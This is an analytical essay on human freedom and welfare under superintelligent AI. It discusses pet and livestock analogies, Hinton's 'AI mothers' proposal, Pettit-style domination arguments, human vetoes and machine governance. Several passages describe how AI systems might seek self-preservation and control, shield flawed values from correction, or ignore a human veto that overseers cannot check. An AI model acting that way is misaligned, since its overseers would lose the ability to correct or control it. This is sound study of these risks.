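*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI systems, and only later with AI alone. Even in a slow transition, important work could drift away from what people value while humans still appear to be doing it. This could happen if the humans in those teams let the AI's judgment replace their own and the teams still win on efficiency. The spending model gives another reason not to wait. When productivity falls from 100 to 50, an indifferent ruler cuts spending from 225 to about 56, so people lose three quarters of what he spent on them while they are still half as useful as before.

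*Position* therefore argues that governments should pass its tax early, while they still have a reason to. Kulveit and colleagues also want taxes on AI revenue and rules that keep humans in important decisions, but they expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies and states, the harder they will try to get round it. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for the long run. Lasting protection would require either limits that bind rulers who have nothing to gain from keeping them, or machines that care about people for their own sake, as parents care about their children.

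## Pets, livestock and children, and whether a kind master is enough

People who hope to live well under machines often have in mind how people treat pets or children. Many people feed a dog for fifteen years, and a child for longer, though neither earns them anything. In both relationships one side is far cleverer than the other, so the gap in ability is more like the one between a superintelligence and people than the gap between Cortés and Moctezuma was.

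### Lucky pets

The best-known remark on the subject comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life article about a robot in California. Minsky said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said. He later disputed other quotations in the article, but people have repeated this one ever since.

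Some people like the idea of being pets to smarter machines. In 2015 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said people would want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time. He added that he had started feeding his dog fillet steak because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated.

Minsky was gloomy and Wozniak cheerful, but both were thinking of a well-loved dog. The full comparison is with all animals that live under human power, most of which are not dogs.

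### More than thirty farm animals for each pet

People slaughtered 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, according to United Nations figures in Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. For 2023, Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* gives more than 85.4 billion. The great majority were chickens.

A meat chicken lives only about six weeks, so yearly totals exaggerate how many animals are alive at once. Green Queen, a food news site, reports an estimate that factory farms hold about 23 billion land animals at any moment, or 74% of all farmed land animals, which implies a total of about 31 billion. Rough estimates of the number of pet dogs and cats are usually below a billion, so there are more than thirty farmed land animals for each one.

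Wild animals have mostly declined. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, roughly as much as all the dogs, while livestock weigh about 630 million. The conservation group WWF tracks thousands of populations of wild vertebrates, which shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2020. The average gives small and large populations equal weight, so it doesn't mean that 73% of the animals disappeared.

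Some species benefit from people without living in their homes. In northern Mozambique, a small bird called the honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. The people take the honey and leave the wax, which the bird eats. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that using a traditional call raised honey-hunters' chance of finding a nest with a honeyguide's help from about one in six to more than half. The bird is much less intelligent than a human, but it knows where the nests are and can fly away.

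| Animal | What people want from it | Can it leave? | How it usually lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | Its company | Seldom | Well fed and often loved, but the owner decides whether it breeds and sometimes when it dies |
| Meat chicken | Its body | No | About six weeks, usually in a crowded shed |
| Honeybee colony | Honey and pollination | Yes, by swarming | With shelter and some treatment for disease |
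| Honeyguide | Directions | Yes | Wild, with wax as payment |
| Wild animal on land nobody wants | Nothing | Yes | Much as before |
| Wild animal on land people want | The land | Only if there is somewhere else to live | Badly, or not for long |

Optimists sometimes argue that people ignore plankton, avoid jellyfish and cultivate bees, and that relationships like these vastly outnumber cases in which one species sets out to destroy another. They add that greater ability wouldn't change the odds, since it makes a weaker species easier to avoid as well as easier to destroy. But as human ability has grown, people have turned more land into farms and towns, and large wild animals have become scarcer. People rarely set out to destroy these animals, but they wanted the land and would have had to give something up to leave it alone.

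The base rate of good treatment could be high or very low, depending on whether one counts species, wild animals or the animals people directly control. The reasons some animals do better than others are more useful than the counts.

### Why the dog does better than the pig

An animal's intelligence doesn't explain how people treat it. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people think themselves cleverer than chickens and so don't consider them worthy of rights (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). But pigs do about as well as dogs on many tests of learning and memory, and people eat hundreds of millions of pigs. Rabbits are an even clearer case, because people keep the same species as pets, raise it for meat, use it in laboratories and poison it as a pest.

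A farmer needs his chickens much more than a family needs its dog, but the dog is treated better because the family wants it to be well, at least most of the time. The chickens can't refuse to grow, any more than a Congolese villager could refuse to collect rubber, so the farmer has no reason to treat them better than their growth requires.

Concern can also come from outsiders. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012, after campaigns by people who owned no hens. The hens did nothing to bring this about and had nothing to offer in return. This supports the hope that even slight concern will help when acting on it requires little sacrifice, since better housing adds only a little to the price of an egg. But farmers had already used the cages for decades, and hens elsewhere still live in them.

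These analogies apply to machines only if the same causes would be present. People raise chickens to eat them. A superintelligence wouldn't eat, so it would have no reason to farm humans unless they produced something it couldn't make more efficiently another way. Butler's livestock, too, were comfortable only as long as they were useful in this way.

The pet comparison holds only if the machine enjoys human company. People's fondness for dogs developed over at least 15,000 years of living with them, helped by breeders who favoured animals that people find appealing. People and machines have no such history, although developers could try to build machines that are fond of people.

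Even an affectionate owner keeps only as many pets as he wants. People's love of dogs hasn't led them to house every dog, and American shelters killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024. People also breed pets to suit themselves, which is why many pugs have trouble breathing. If machines kept us as pets, the outcome Minsky called lucky, they might keep only a small number of people and alter their descendants to be better company.

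### A mother instead of an assistant

Hinton prefers to compare AI to a mother and people to her baby. In August 2025 he proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". Egan reports his argument in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton argues that a capable system will soon acquire two further goals, staying alive and gaining more control. Companies hope to keep such systems submissive, but he thinks this won't work, because a superintelligence could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He concludes that the machine has to care about people. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

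He has repeated the idea many times since. BetaKit reported that at a conference in Toronto in 2026, he showed a slide expressing the hope that AI mothers would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". He said that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal the best he could do so far. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that he said that August that because people are still in control, it might still be possible to make AI care more about people than about itself.

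An AI might be able to rewrite its own code, and Hinton addressed this possibility in Tenerife. A mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, he said, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This seems right. An agent judges a change to its goals by its current goals, so one that really cared about people would see losing that care as a harm to them. But a machine with a slightly wrong idea of care would protect that idea too. For example, if it cared only about keeping people alive and calm, it wouldn't want anyone to teach it to value their freedom.

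### Testing the mother

Mothers care for their babies partly because parents who neglected their young left fewer descendants, and no machine has that evolutionary history. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that women have a maternal instinct that switches on at birth. Many mothers don't bond with their babies at once, but often learn to over time.

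This objection counts more against the word "instinct" than against the proposal. If mothers partly learn how to care for their children, and adoptive parents can learn to care for a child with none of their genes, then perhaps something other than a mammal could learn it too. The variation in maternal care is more worrying. In mid-nineteenth-century Milan, parents left about a third of newborn babies at the foundling home, and many of those babies died. Poverty was one of the main reasons, so a superintelligence may be less likely to abandon those in its care, since it wouldn't have to choose between feeding a child and feeding itself.

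The number of mothers matters as well. Suppose one mother in a thousand is a danger to her child. In a town of a thousand families, one child is in danger, and a grandmother or a court may step in. Now suppose a single machine is mother to everybody, with the same chance of being dangerous. The average risk to each person is the same, but if the machine is dangerous, everyone is in danger at once and nobody outside its care can step in. Hinton's caring AIs that guard against rogue ones are an answer to this if there are several of them and the rogue isn't the strongest.

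A baby also controls little. It can get milk or company by crying, but it can't decide where the family lives or whether to have an injection. A population in that position would do well on income, health and probably security, but would have no say in decisions.

Most babies grow up, and good parents spend years preparing them to manage alone. The humans in Hinton's analogy would never become independent, because the gap between them and the machine would remain or widen. They would be more like disabled adults whose guardians make decisions for them. In many countries courts supervise guardians and can replace them, because legislators didn't think affection was enough of a safeguard.

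Some writers reverse the comparison and treat the machine as the child. In 1950, Alan Turing compared training a machine to bringing up a child. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes controlling young systems strictly, then gradually loosening control as they develop, as parents do with a growing child. If that went well, people would end up like the elderly parents of a very successful adult. Elderly parents often do get good care, but they have usually earned some of it by raising the child, and many can rely on a pension and a vote if that care fails.

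### Whether anyone can build it

Hinton has said from the start that he doesn't know how to build his AI mothers. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that researchers still have no reliable way to make a superintelligence put human safety first. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) suggests putting a model's training text in a chosen order and presenting it as a kind of first-person experience, so that the model's values develop along with its knowledge. The paper calls this food for thought and doesn't claim to have a concrete solution.

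When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really." In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tried it in a very small simulated world. A few people get thirsty, and a program can bring them water, replace poisoned water, or continue with its own task, which earns it a reward. A "mother" program judges the first program's choices and stops the harmful ones during training, but is absent afterward.

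The program learns to score each action by the least harm it could still guarantee after taking that action. For example, suppose the water is poisoned and a thirsty person can wait only two steps. If the program does its own task first, it causes no harm at that moment but leaves too little time to help safely, so only replacing the water scores well enough. A separate rule then forbids low-scoring actions, however much reward they would bring. In a second experiment, on water and speech, the protected programs used no harmful words in 270 conversations and caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials.

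Some of the side results are more informative than the success. A program whose goal and inputs ignored what happened to people learned exactly the same behaviour whichever outcomes Balogh counted as harmful, so care had to come from outside its own goal. A rule that only scaled down the value of harmful actions failed once the program's own reward was large enough. When Balogh trained the mother only on situations that the program usually got into, her visible error was about one in a million, but her error across everything that could have happened was between 13 and 27%. Balogh fixed this by including judgments of actions that the program hadn't chosen, which is feasible in a world with 27 kinds of situation but not in a whole country.

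The care in Balogh's program survives because the program can't access the rule that enforces it. Balogh has no general result on whether the program would choose to keep its care. The mother in Hinton's analogy could remove her instinct but doesn't want to, and nobody has demonstrated that preference in a machine.

### Dignity and collaboration

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs and an old friend of Hinton's, thinks he has framed the problem wrongly. She told CNN that she wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency, and that nobody should ever have to give up their dignity. A year later, on a panel with him, she objected to both fear-mongering and utopian talk, and called AI a powerful tool that can do harm in the wrong hands.

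Li's response doesn't answer Hinton's question, because Hinton is asking what to do if AI stops being a tool. If people could keep a superintelligence as a tool, they wouldn't need it to love them. But Li is right about a drawback of Hinton's good outcome that Hinton tends to pass over, which is that people would have as little agency as a well-cared-for baby.

Emmett Shear, who was briefly head of OpenAI and now runs an AI company called Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it. This would give people more standing than babies have in Hinton's analogy. Unequal parties can collaborate, as people and honeyguides do, but the bird has something to trade. Machines that could do everything people do would need some other reason to collaborate, and the most likely one is that they cared about people, as Hinton proposed.

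### Free only while the master is kind

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the search for a kind machine misses the point, because people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it never harmed them.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. In his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A slave with a gentle master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Pettit's distinction between people who escape interference "because the powers that be quite like you" and people who are secure against it, and a loved pet belongs in the first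 group.

On this view, interference does not always make a person unfree, and a person can be unfree without it. *Digital Domination* (2025) borrows Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. The friend interferes with his choices but may not dominate him. A slave who guesses what his master wants and does it in advance is under control even though nobody interferes with him.

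The philosopher Morgan Luck has set out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

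Sparrow devotes most of his argument to the fourth step. He says a machine that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Even if it asked people what they wanted and then did it, they would not be free, because he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", so that a government must both justify itself and face removal if it fails to convince. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but most people who write about superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent machine.

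Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone, it would still have the power to do so. Making such a desire impossible might protect freedom, but he doubts that anyone could do it, or that the result would count as an agent. Doing it would also lock in any mistakes the designers had made about human interests.

Sparrow's last argument uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He thinks people under a superintelligence would know that their luck could run out, and would try to please it as dogs try to please their owners.

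The third step faces a well-known difficulty. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that nobody can be free by Pettit's standard, because a large enough group of their neighbours could always band together and enslave them. Defenders of Pettit answer that people who haven't organised aren't a master. That answer is reasonable for neighbours but gives no reassurance about machines, because a single system wouldn't need to organise, and thousands of copies with the same goals could do so easily.

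The second step looks more doubtful. Even if domination is always bad, people may reasonably accept some of it to escape hunger or early death. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pet, though he would call that a threat and not a promise. Many people today are also already dominated by a ruler they can't remove. For them, the comparison would depend on whether that ruler or a machine government would treat them better, and which they would have more chance of removing.

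### The same argument about God

Luck (2024) replied in the same journal a year later with *Freedom, AI and God*, which first explains why it matters so much whether life as a pet is bad. People board planes that might crash because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everybody survived, people would stay at home without needing to know the odds. If Sparrow is right, building superintelligence is like boarding that plane. Luck adds in a footnote that this assumes the other options are no worse, which someone without access to a doctor might dispute.

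Luck then puts God in place of the machine. If people shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, they shouldn't want God to exist either. This would be surprising, since many people who don't believe in God would be glad to be wrong. Luck uses a minimal conception of God, as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being whose goodness follows from those qualities. He looks for a reason among Sparrow's that applies only to machines.

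He doesn't find one. A good God would still dominate people, as a benevolent dictator does. God might consult people before acting, but they couldn't remove him. God can't want to do evil, yet few philosophers conclude that God isn't an agent, so a machine with fixed good desires might be an agent too. Nobody can look God in the eye as an equal.

A consistent follower of Pettit could accept the result. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. Luck's argument won't persuade anyone who agrees with Nagel.

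Luck's God is also good by definition, whereas a machine would be good only if its developers had succeeded, and nobody could be sure that they had. This difference doesn't affect whether the machine dominates people, but it does affect how glad they should be to have it. Someone deciding whether to build such a machine could consistently refuse a master that is probably all right, even if they would welcome a perfect one.

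Luck's own solution is to weaken the first step. He imagines that humanity, made rich and decadent by its machines, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one future, a superintelligence that can't act against human interests lets this happen, and all other sentient life ends up dead or enslaved. In another, the machine can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the machine dominates people. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody stopping them for the right reasons, which he calls optimal freedom and compares to the position of children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents inevitably dominate their children, and that removing this power entirely would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

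The alien example does show that some harms are bad enough to justify limiting human freedom. But it depends on all of humanity going wrong at once. When one group threatens another, courts and police can stop it, and citizens can replace the officials who run them. Luck also acknowledges that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are, so the parental case shows only that domination is sometimes permissible. He isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of master, and claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom wouldn't be what made its rule bad.

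### Exits, vetoes and constitutions

Sparrow and Luck both assume that people couldn't control a superintelligence. If people could still leave or overrule it, they might have its help without being at its mercy.

People can leave a ruler only if they have somewhere to go, as Costa Rica's banana workers did when they could work in the coffee harvest. If there were several machine governments, people might move from one to another, provided that another would take them in. If there were only one, they could leave only if it allowed a territory outside its control, and their freedom would still depend on its permission. Leaving would also put little pressure on a ruler that didn't need them.

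*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines vetoes and constitutions through an arrangement that gives people nearly every protection they could ask for. In it, a superintelligence has one limited job, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must regularly renew its mandate. The system also sincerely tries to do its job.

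Rost concludes that a system far more capable than people would still dominate them. Legislators can control an independent central bank because they can see what inflation is doing and can change the bank's mandate if they dislike the result. They couldn't judge the system this way, and it could influence the measures they used. A right to override it would mean little if they couldn't tell when to do so or couldn't enforce the decision.

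The system's job would also tend to grow, and each step could be fully democratic. Legislatures might give it more work because the first job went well, or let it exceed its powers in an emergency and approve this afterwards.

Several safeguards may not be much better than one. If a parliament, a court and an inspectorate each independently catch nine abuses out of ten, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same experts to understand the machine, and the experts misunderstand one case in ten, one in ten gets through. Rost thinks something like this would happen, because each check depends on people being able to evaluate the system for themselves.

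It is still unclear why a superintelligence would obey a human veto. It might value human control, but then people would again depend on its values. It might be built so that it can't disobey, but no one has shown how to do that with a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to disobey, in which case it isn't the kind of system people are worried about. Rost adds that it might choose to accept correction in order to keep people's trust. That would be welcome, but it wouldn't make people free by Pettit's standard, because the system could change its mind.

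*The Veto Variable* points out that a human veto that could stop an AI at any time and for any reason would be exactly the arbitrary power that Pettit objects to. That doesn't matter if the AI is only a machine. But if it is the kind of being that can be free or unfree, people would be its masters, and a follower of Pettit would have to object to that too.

Rost's analysis covers a single system and leaves open whether several superintelligences with different goals could check one another. Human constitutions work roughly this way. They restrain a president because judges, officers and voters of about his own strength will refuse to go along with him. Machines of similar ability might likewise restrain one that broke its mandate, and they could understand what it was doing when people couldn't.

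How free people would be then depends on what the other machines answer to. If they answer only to each other, people have several masters instead of one, which may be safer but isn't freedom in Pettit's sense. If they reliably answer to people, most of the domination is gone, but only because someone has managed to control several superintelligences. Luck notes that Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so a partial success would still be worth having. For example, a person who could appeal from one machine to another, and sometimes win, would be much freer than a pet, though less free than a citizen of Norway.

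## Whether wiser rulers govern better

Norwegians may be freer than anyone could be under machine rule, but most people live under governments that work less well than Norway's. Some of them might accept a master in exchange for clean water and honest courts. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether a wiser ruler would provide such things, and there is now some evidence on the question.

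### What machines might do better

A minister may have one evening to read about a new law, whereas a machine could read every comment on it, study every trial of a similar law abroad, and then track the law's effects in each town. The Jakarta Post (2026) describes the imagined replacements for politicians as "super-intelligent, disinterested and incorruptible", with no need to sleep, and presents the idea as both tempting and terrifying.

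Tired officials may well make worse decisions, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests just after a break and almost none just before the next one. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in each session, which could explain much of the pattern.

Inconsistency is better documented. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum cases, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88%. A single system that applied one standard to everybody would remove this disparity.

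A machine also has no use for a bribe. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said in January 2026 that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, according to Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). He called Albania a country of cousins, where it is hard to make dealings completely fair.

A ruler that was merely competent and honest could save millions of lives in the worst-governed countries. Nearly five million children under five die each year, most of them from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat, and the gap in child deaths between Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests that a government can do a lot to prevent them. But ability makes a ruler with bad aims more dangerous, so the argument holds only for a machine whose aims roughly match its subjects' needs.

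### From Plato's navigator to Brennan's quiz

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship. The owner, who stands for the people, is the biggest and strongest person on board but is slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors fight over the helm, insist that nobody can teach navigation, and drug the owner to get control. They call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato concluded that philosophers should rule. He also wanted to forbid them private property so that they would have nothing to gain from office. A machine might meet that condition more easily than a human.

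The philosopher Renford Bambrough pointed out in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the owner decides which port. Governing includes choosing the port, as when a country decides whether to spend more on schools or on care for the old. Also, Plato's navigator will drown if the ship sinks, whereas a machine might survive a disaster that killed the people it governed.

John Stuart Mill wanted knowledgeable people to have more influence than others, but not total control. In 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He insisted that the educated must never have enough votes to defeat everybody else, because they would then pass laws in their own interest. Two years later he considered a ruler much closer to a superintelligence, a well-meaning despot of superhuman mental energy who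 manages all the affairs of a passive people. Mill rejected this even as an ideal. He thought that people who never decide anything together lose the ability to do so, and eventually the wish. They would lose purpose as well as a say in decisions, and figures on income and health wouldn't show that loss.

The American philosopher Jason Brennan revived the case for rule by the knowledgeable, which he calls epistocracy, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that a jury wrongs a defendant if it convicts him out of ignorance or spite. Voters also impose decisions that other people can't escape, and surveys have found for decades that many voters don't know basic facts about politics. So he thinks citizens are entitled to a competent electorate, much as defendants are to a competent jury. In one of his proposals, everybody votes and takes a short quiz. Statisticians then estimate how the same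 population, with the same incomes, ages and races, would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the government follows the estimate.

An AI could do that calculation very well. But somebody has to write the quiz, and the method assumes that, after statisticians adjust for everything they recorded, people who know the answers differ from the rest only in knowledge. If well-informed people also have interests that nobody recorded, the statisticians will mistake the effects of those interests for the effects of knowledge.

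Large electorates can also be wiser than their members, as the Marquis de Condorcet explained in 1785. If each voter has a 51% chance of picking the better of two options, and they all decide independently, a majority of 1,001 voters will pick it about 74% of the time and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. Real voters copy one another, so the true figures are lower. If each voter has only a 49% chance, a larger crowd does worse. Voters who all consult the same chatbot would lose the benefit of numbers if they simply adopted its answer, because their majority would be no more reliable than the chatbot.

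### What makes the expert boss?

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that this entitles those people to rule. He grants that an expert might be correct, but asks, "what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows which operation a patient needs still can't perform it without the patient's consent.

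Estlund argues that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. People can agree that some doctors are better than others by seeing which patients recover, but any test of political wisdom already includes opinions about what matters, so they can't agree in the same way on who is politically wise. Even a group that is clearly better educated may share an undetected bias that does more harm than its education does good.

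This argument is harder to defend when the would-be ruler is a superintelligence rather than a university graduate. If the machine had correctly forecast every recession and epidemic for thirty years, hardly any reasonable person would deny that it was good at forecasting. But a forecast doesn't settle how many jobs are worth losing to slow an epidemic, and nobody can check an answer to that question against events. The machine's record would justify letting it make the forecasts, and probably listening to its advice on questions like that one.

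Estlund's theory leaves an opening for machine rule, though. He thinks a person can be under someone's authority without agreeing to it if refusing to agree would be wrong. For example, if a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, he can't escape this duty by saying he never accepted her authority. A defender of machine rule could say that badly governed countries are in a permanent emergency because children are dying whom a better government would save. But the flight attendant's authority covers only what the emergency requires, and it ends when the ambulances arrive. Human governments have often kept emergency powers for decades, and a ruling machine would itself decide when the emergency was over.

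Richard Arneson, another philosopher, rejects Estlund's starting point and holds that the right form of government is whichever one produces the best results over time. On his view, a machine that reliably governed better would have a right to rule, so the case for machine rule depends on whether it would in fact govern better.

### The knowledge that nobody has collected

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could know enough to run an economy well. Much of the necessary knowledge consists of small facts that only somebody on the spot knows, such as which lorry is half empty today. Prices let people act on facts they have never heard. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up, and factories all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

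Some socialists answered that planners only needed better computers. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve an economy's equations in less than a second. But the statistician Cosma Shalizi calculated in 2012 that the time needed for a standard planning calculation grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables. If a computer can handle about ten million variables in one second, a problem with a thousand times as many would take it about a thousand years. Approximate methods and faster machines would shorten this enormously, and a superintelligence would presumably have both.

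But Hayek was more concerned with where the planner's data come from. One difficulty is that people lie to rulers. In 1958 Chinese officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the real figure was about 200 million. It then took grain from villages that had none to spare. A machine with satellite images of the fields could have checked those reports. Companies and governments already collect a lot of the information Hayek thought nobody could collect, including the positions of lorries.

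Other knowledge doesn't exist until people act. A woman may not know whether she would accept a longer commute for a bigger flat until she has to choose. A system could predict many such choices from earlier ones, but if it stopped letting people choose, it would have no new choices to learn from and its predictions would get worse. So better computation solves part of Hayek's problem, but the rest is still an objection to a machine that plans everything. A sensible machine ruler could keep markets, local councils and a free press to learn from them. It would then need people as a source of information about what they want, but only as long as it cared what they wanted.

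### Autocrats who promise competence

Some human rulers already ask people to give up an effective vote in return for good management. Defenders of this bargain usually cite Singapore, where income per person rose from about $500 in 1965 to nearly $12,000 in 1990 under Lee Kuan Yew. They less often cite Zaire, where Mobutu Sese Seko ruled during almost the same period and ruined the country.

A leader's ability is hard to separate from luck, partly because good times keep leaders in office. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in a 2005 study of 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.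 The effect was strong in autocracies, but they found no clear effect in democracies. In China, by their figures, income per person grew by less than 2% a year under Mao and by more than 6% a year after his death.

These differences compound over a long rule, and a machine could rule for thirty years, which few human leaders do. If an average leader delivers 2% growth a year, people would end those thirty years about 2.8 times as rich as they started under a leader one standard deviation better than average, but only 16% richer under one equally far below average.

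The success stories in particular are open to doubt. William Easterly and Steven Pennings have argued that growth is so erratic that most celebrated autocrats can't be distinguished statistically from lucky ones. Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of how brightly countries are lit at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35%.

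On average, countries seem to do better economically under democracy than under autocracy. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson compared 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democracies during an economic slump, so the researchers had to separate the effects of democracy from those of the slump. They estimated that a country that becomes a democracy is about 20% richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.7% of extra growth a year. Investment and schooling both rose, and unrest fell. Other economists have found smaller effects with other definitions of democracy, but this research gives little support to the idea that voters hold a country back.

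A leader's death matters much more in an autocracy than in a democracy, probably because parliaments, courts and voters limit what a democratic leader, good or bad, can do. Ability can't explain the difference, because both systems have human leaders. An optimist can reply that human autocrats have only human abilities, but a machine far more able than Lee Kuan Yew might still resemble Mobutu in that nobody could correct its mistakes. People have also been able to compare many autocrats ruling at the same time, which they couldn't do if a single machine governed everyone.

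### Bail and mediation

The best-known evidence that a program can outdo officials comes from New York, where judges must predict whether defendants will return to court if released. In a 2018 study of more than 750,000 defendants, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that judges following a program's predictions could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The study counted missed court dates as crimes.

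Later studies make this result look less general. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined judges who were free to overrule a program's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they overruled it, but the other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the program didn't have. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly selected the cases in which a judge would see a risk score. They found that seeing the score didn't make decisions more accurate, and that always following it would have made them less accurate. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The Wisconsin score came from a simple formula and the New York predictions from a much more flexible program, which may explain part of the difference in results.

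In both places, legislators had already decided what bail is for. It is harder to hand the choice of aim to a machine, and the most interesting work on this has tried to help people decide for themselves. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement they might all accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported that British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and that groups were less divided afterwards.

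Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, then examined whether such tools could help people accept decisions that went against them. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences related to a policy, and a display showed these alongside the policy's predicted support. In an experiment with 181 people, all of whom saw decisions go against their stated preferences, those who used the display thought the decisions more legitimate and trusted the others more. This is encouraging for a council that has listened to everybody. But the experiment measured only whether people felt that a decision was legitimate, so a government that had ignored the public would find the effect just as useful.

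The public seems to want this kind of help only up to a point. In an online survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, 38% said AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful, but only 13.5% said the common ground it found should be the basis for new rules.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

Two governments have shown how badly automated decisions can go, though software was only partly to blame.

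From 2015 to 2019 Australia used a program, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded income for the whole year. The program divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Her average income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would count A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

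Officials had legal advice from 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. They went ahead, removed most of the human checking, and left people to disprove their debts with payslips from years before. When a tribunal ruled against it in individual cases, the department didn't appeal, which kept the question out of the higher courts. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

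The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to score applications for risk and help choose whom to investigate. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Families were usually ruined at the next step, when officials demanded back a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The highest administrative court accepted these demands as lawful until 2019. Many parents had come under suspicion through ordinary investigations of childcare agencies that didn't involve the program.

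| Fault | Who or what was responsible | Would a more intelligent system avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading a year's income over 26 fortnights | Officials, who chose the method. The program did the sum correctly | Yes, if it cared whether the debts were real |
| Treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk | The program, and the people who chose its inputs | Perhaps, though it could guess nationality from other data |
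| Demanding a full year's benefits over a small error | Officials and judges, in how they read the law | Only if it could refuse to apply a harsh rule |
| Ignoring complaints and lost cases | Officials who wanted savings or caught cheats | Only if it had a reason to listen |

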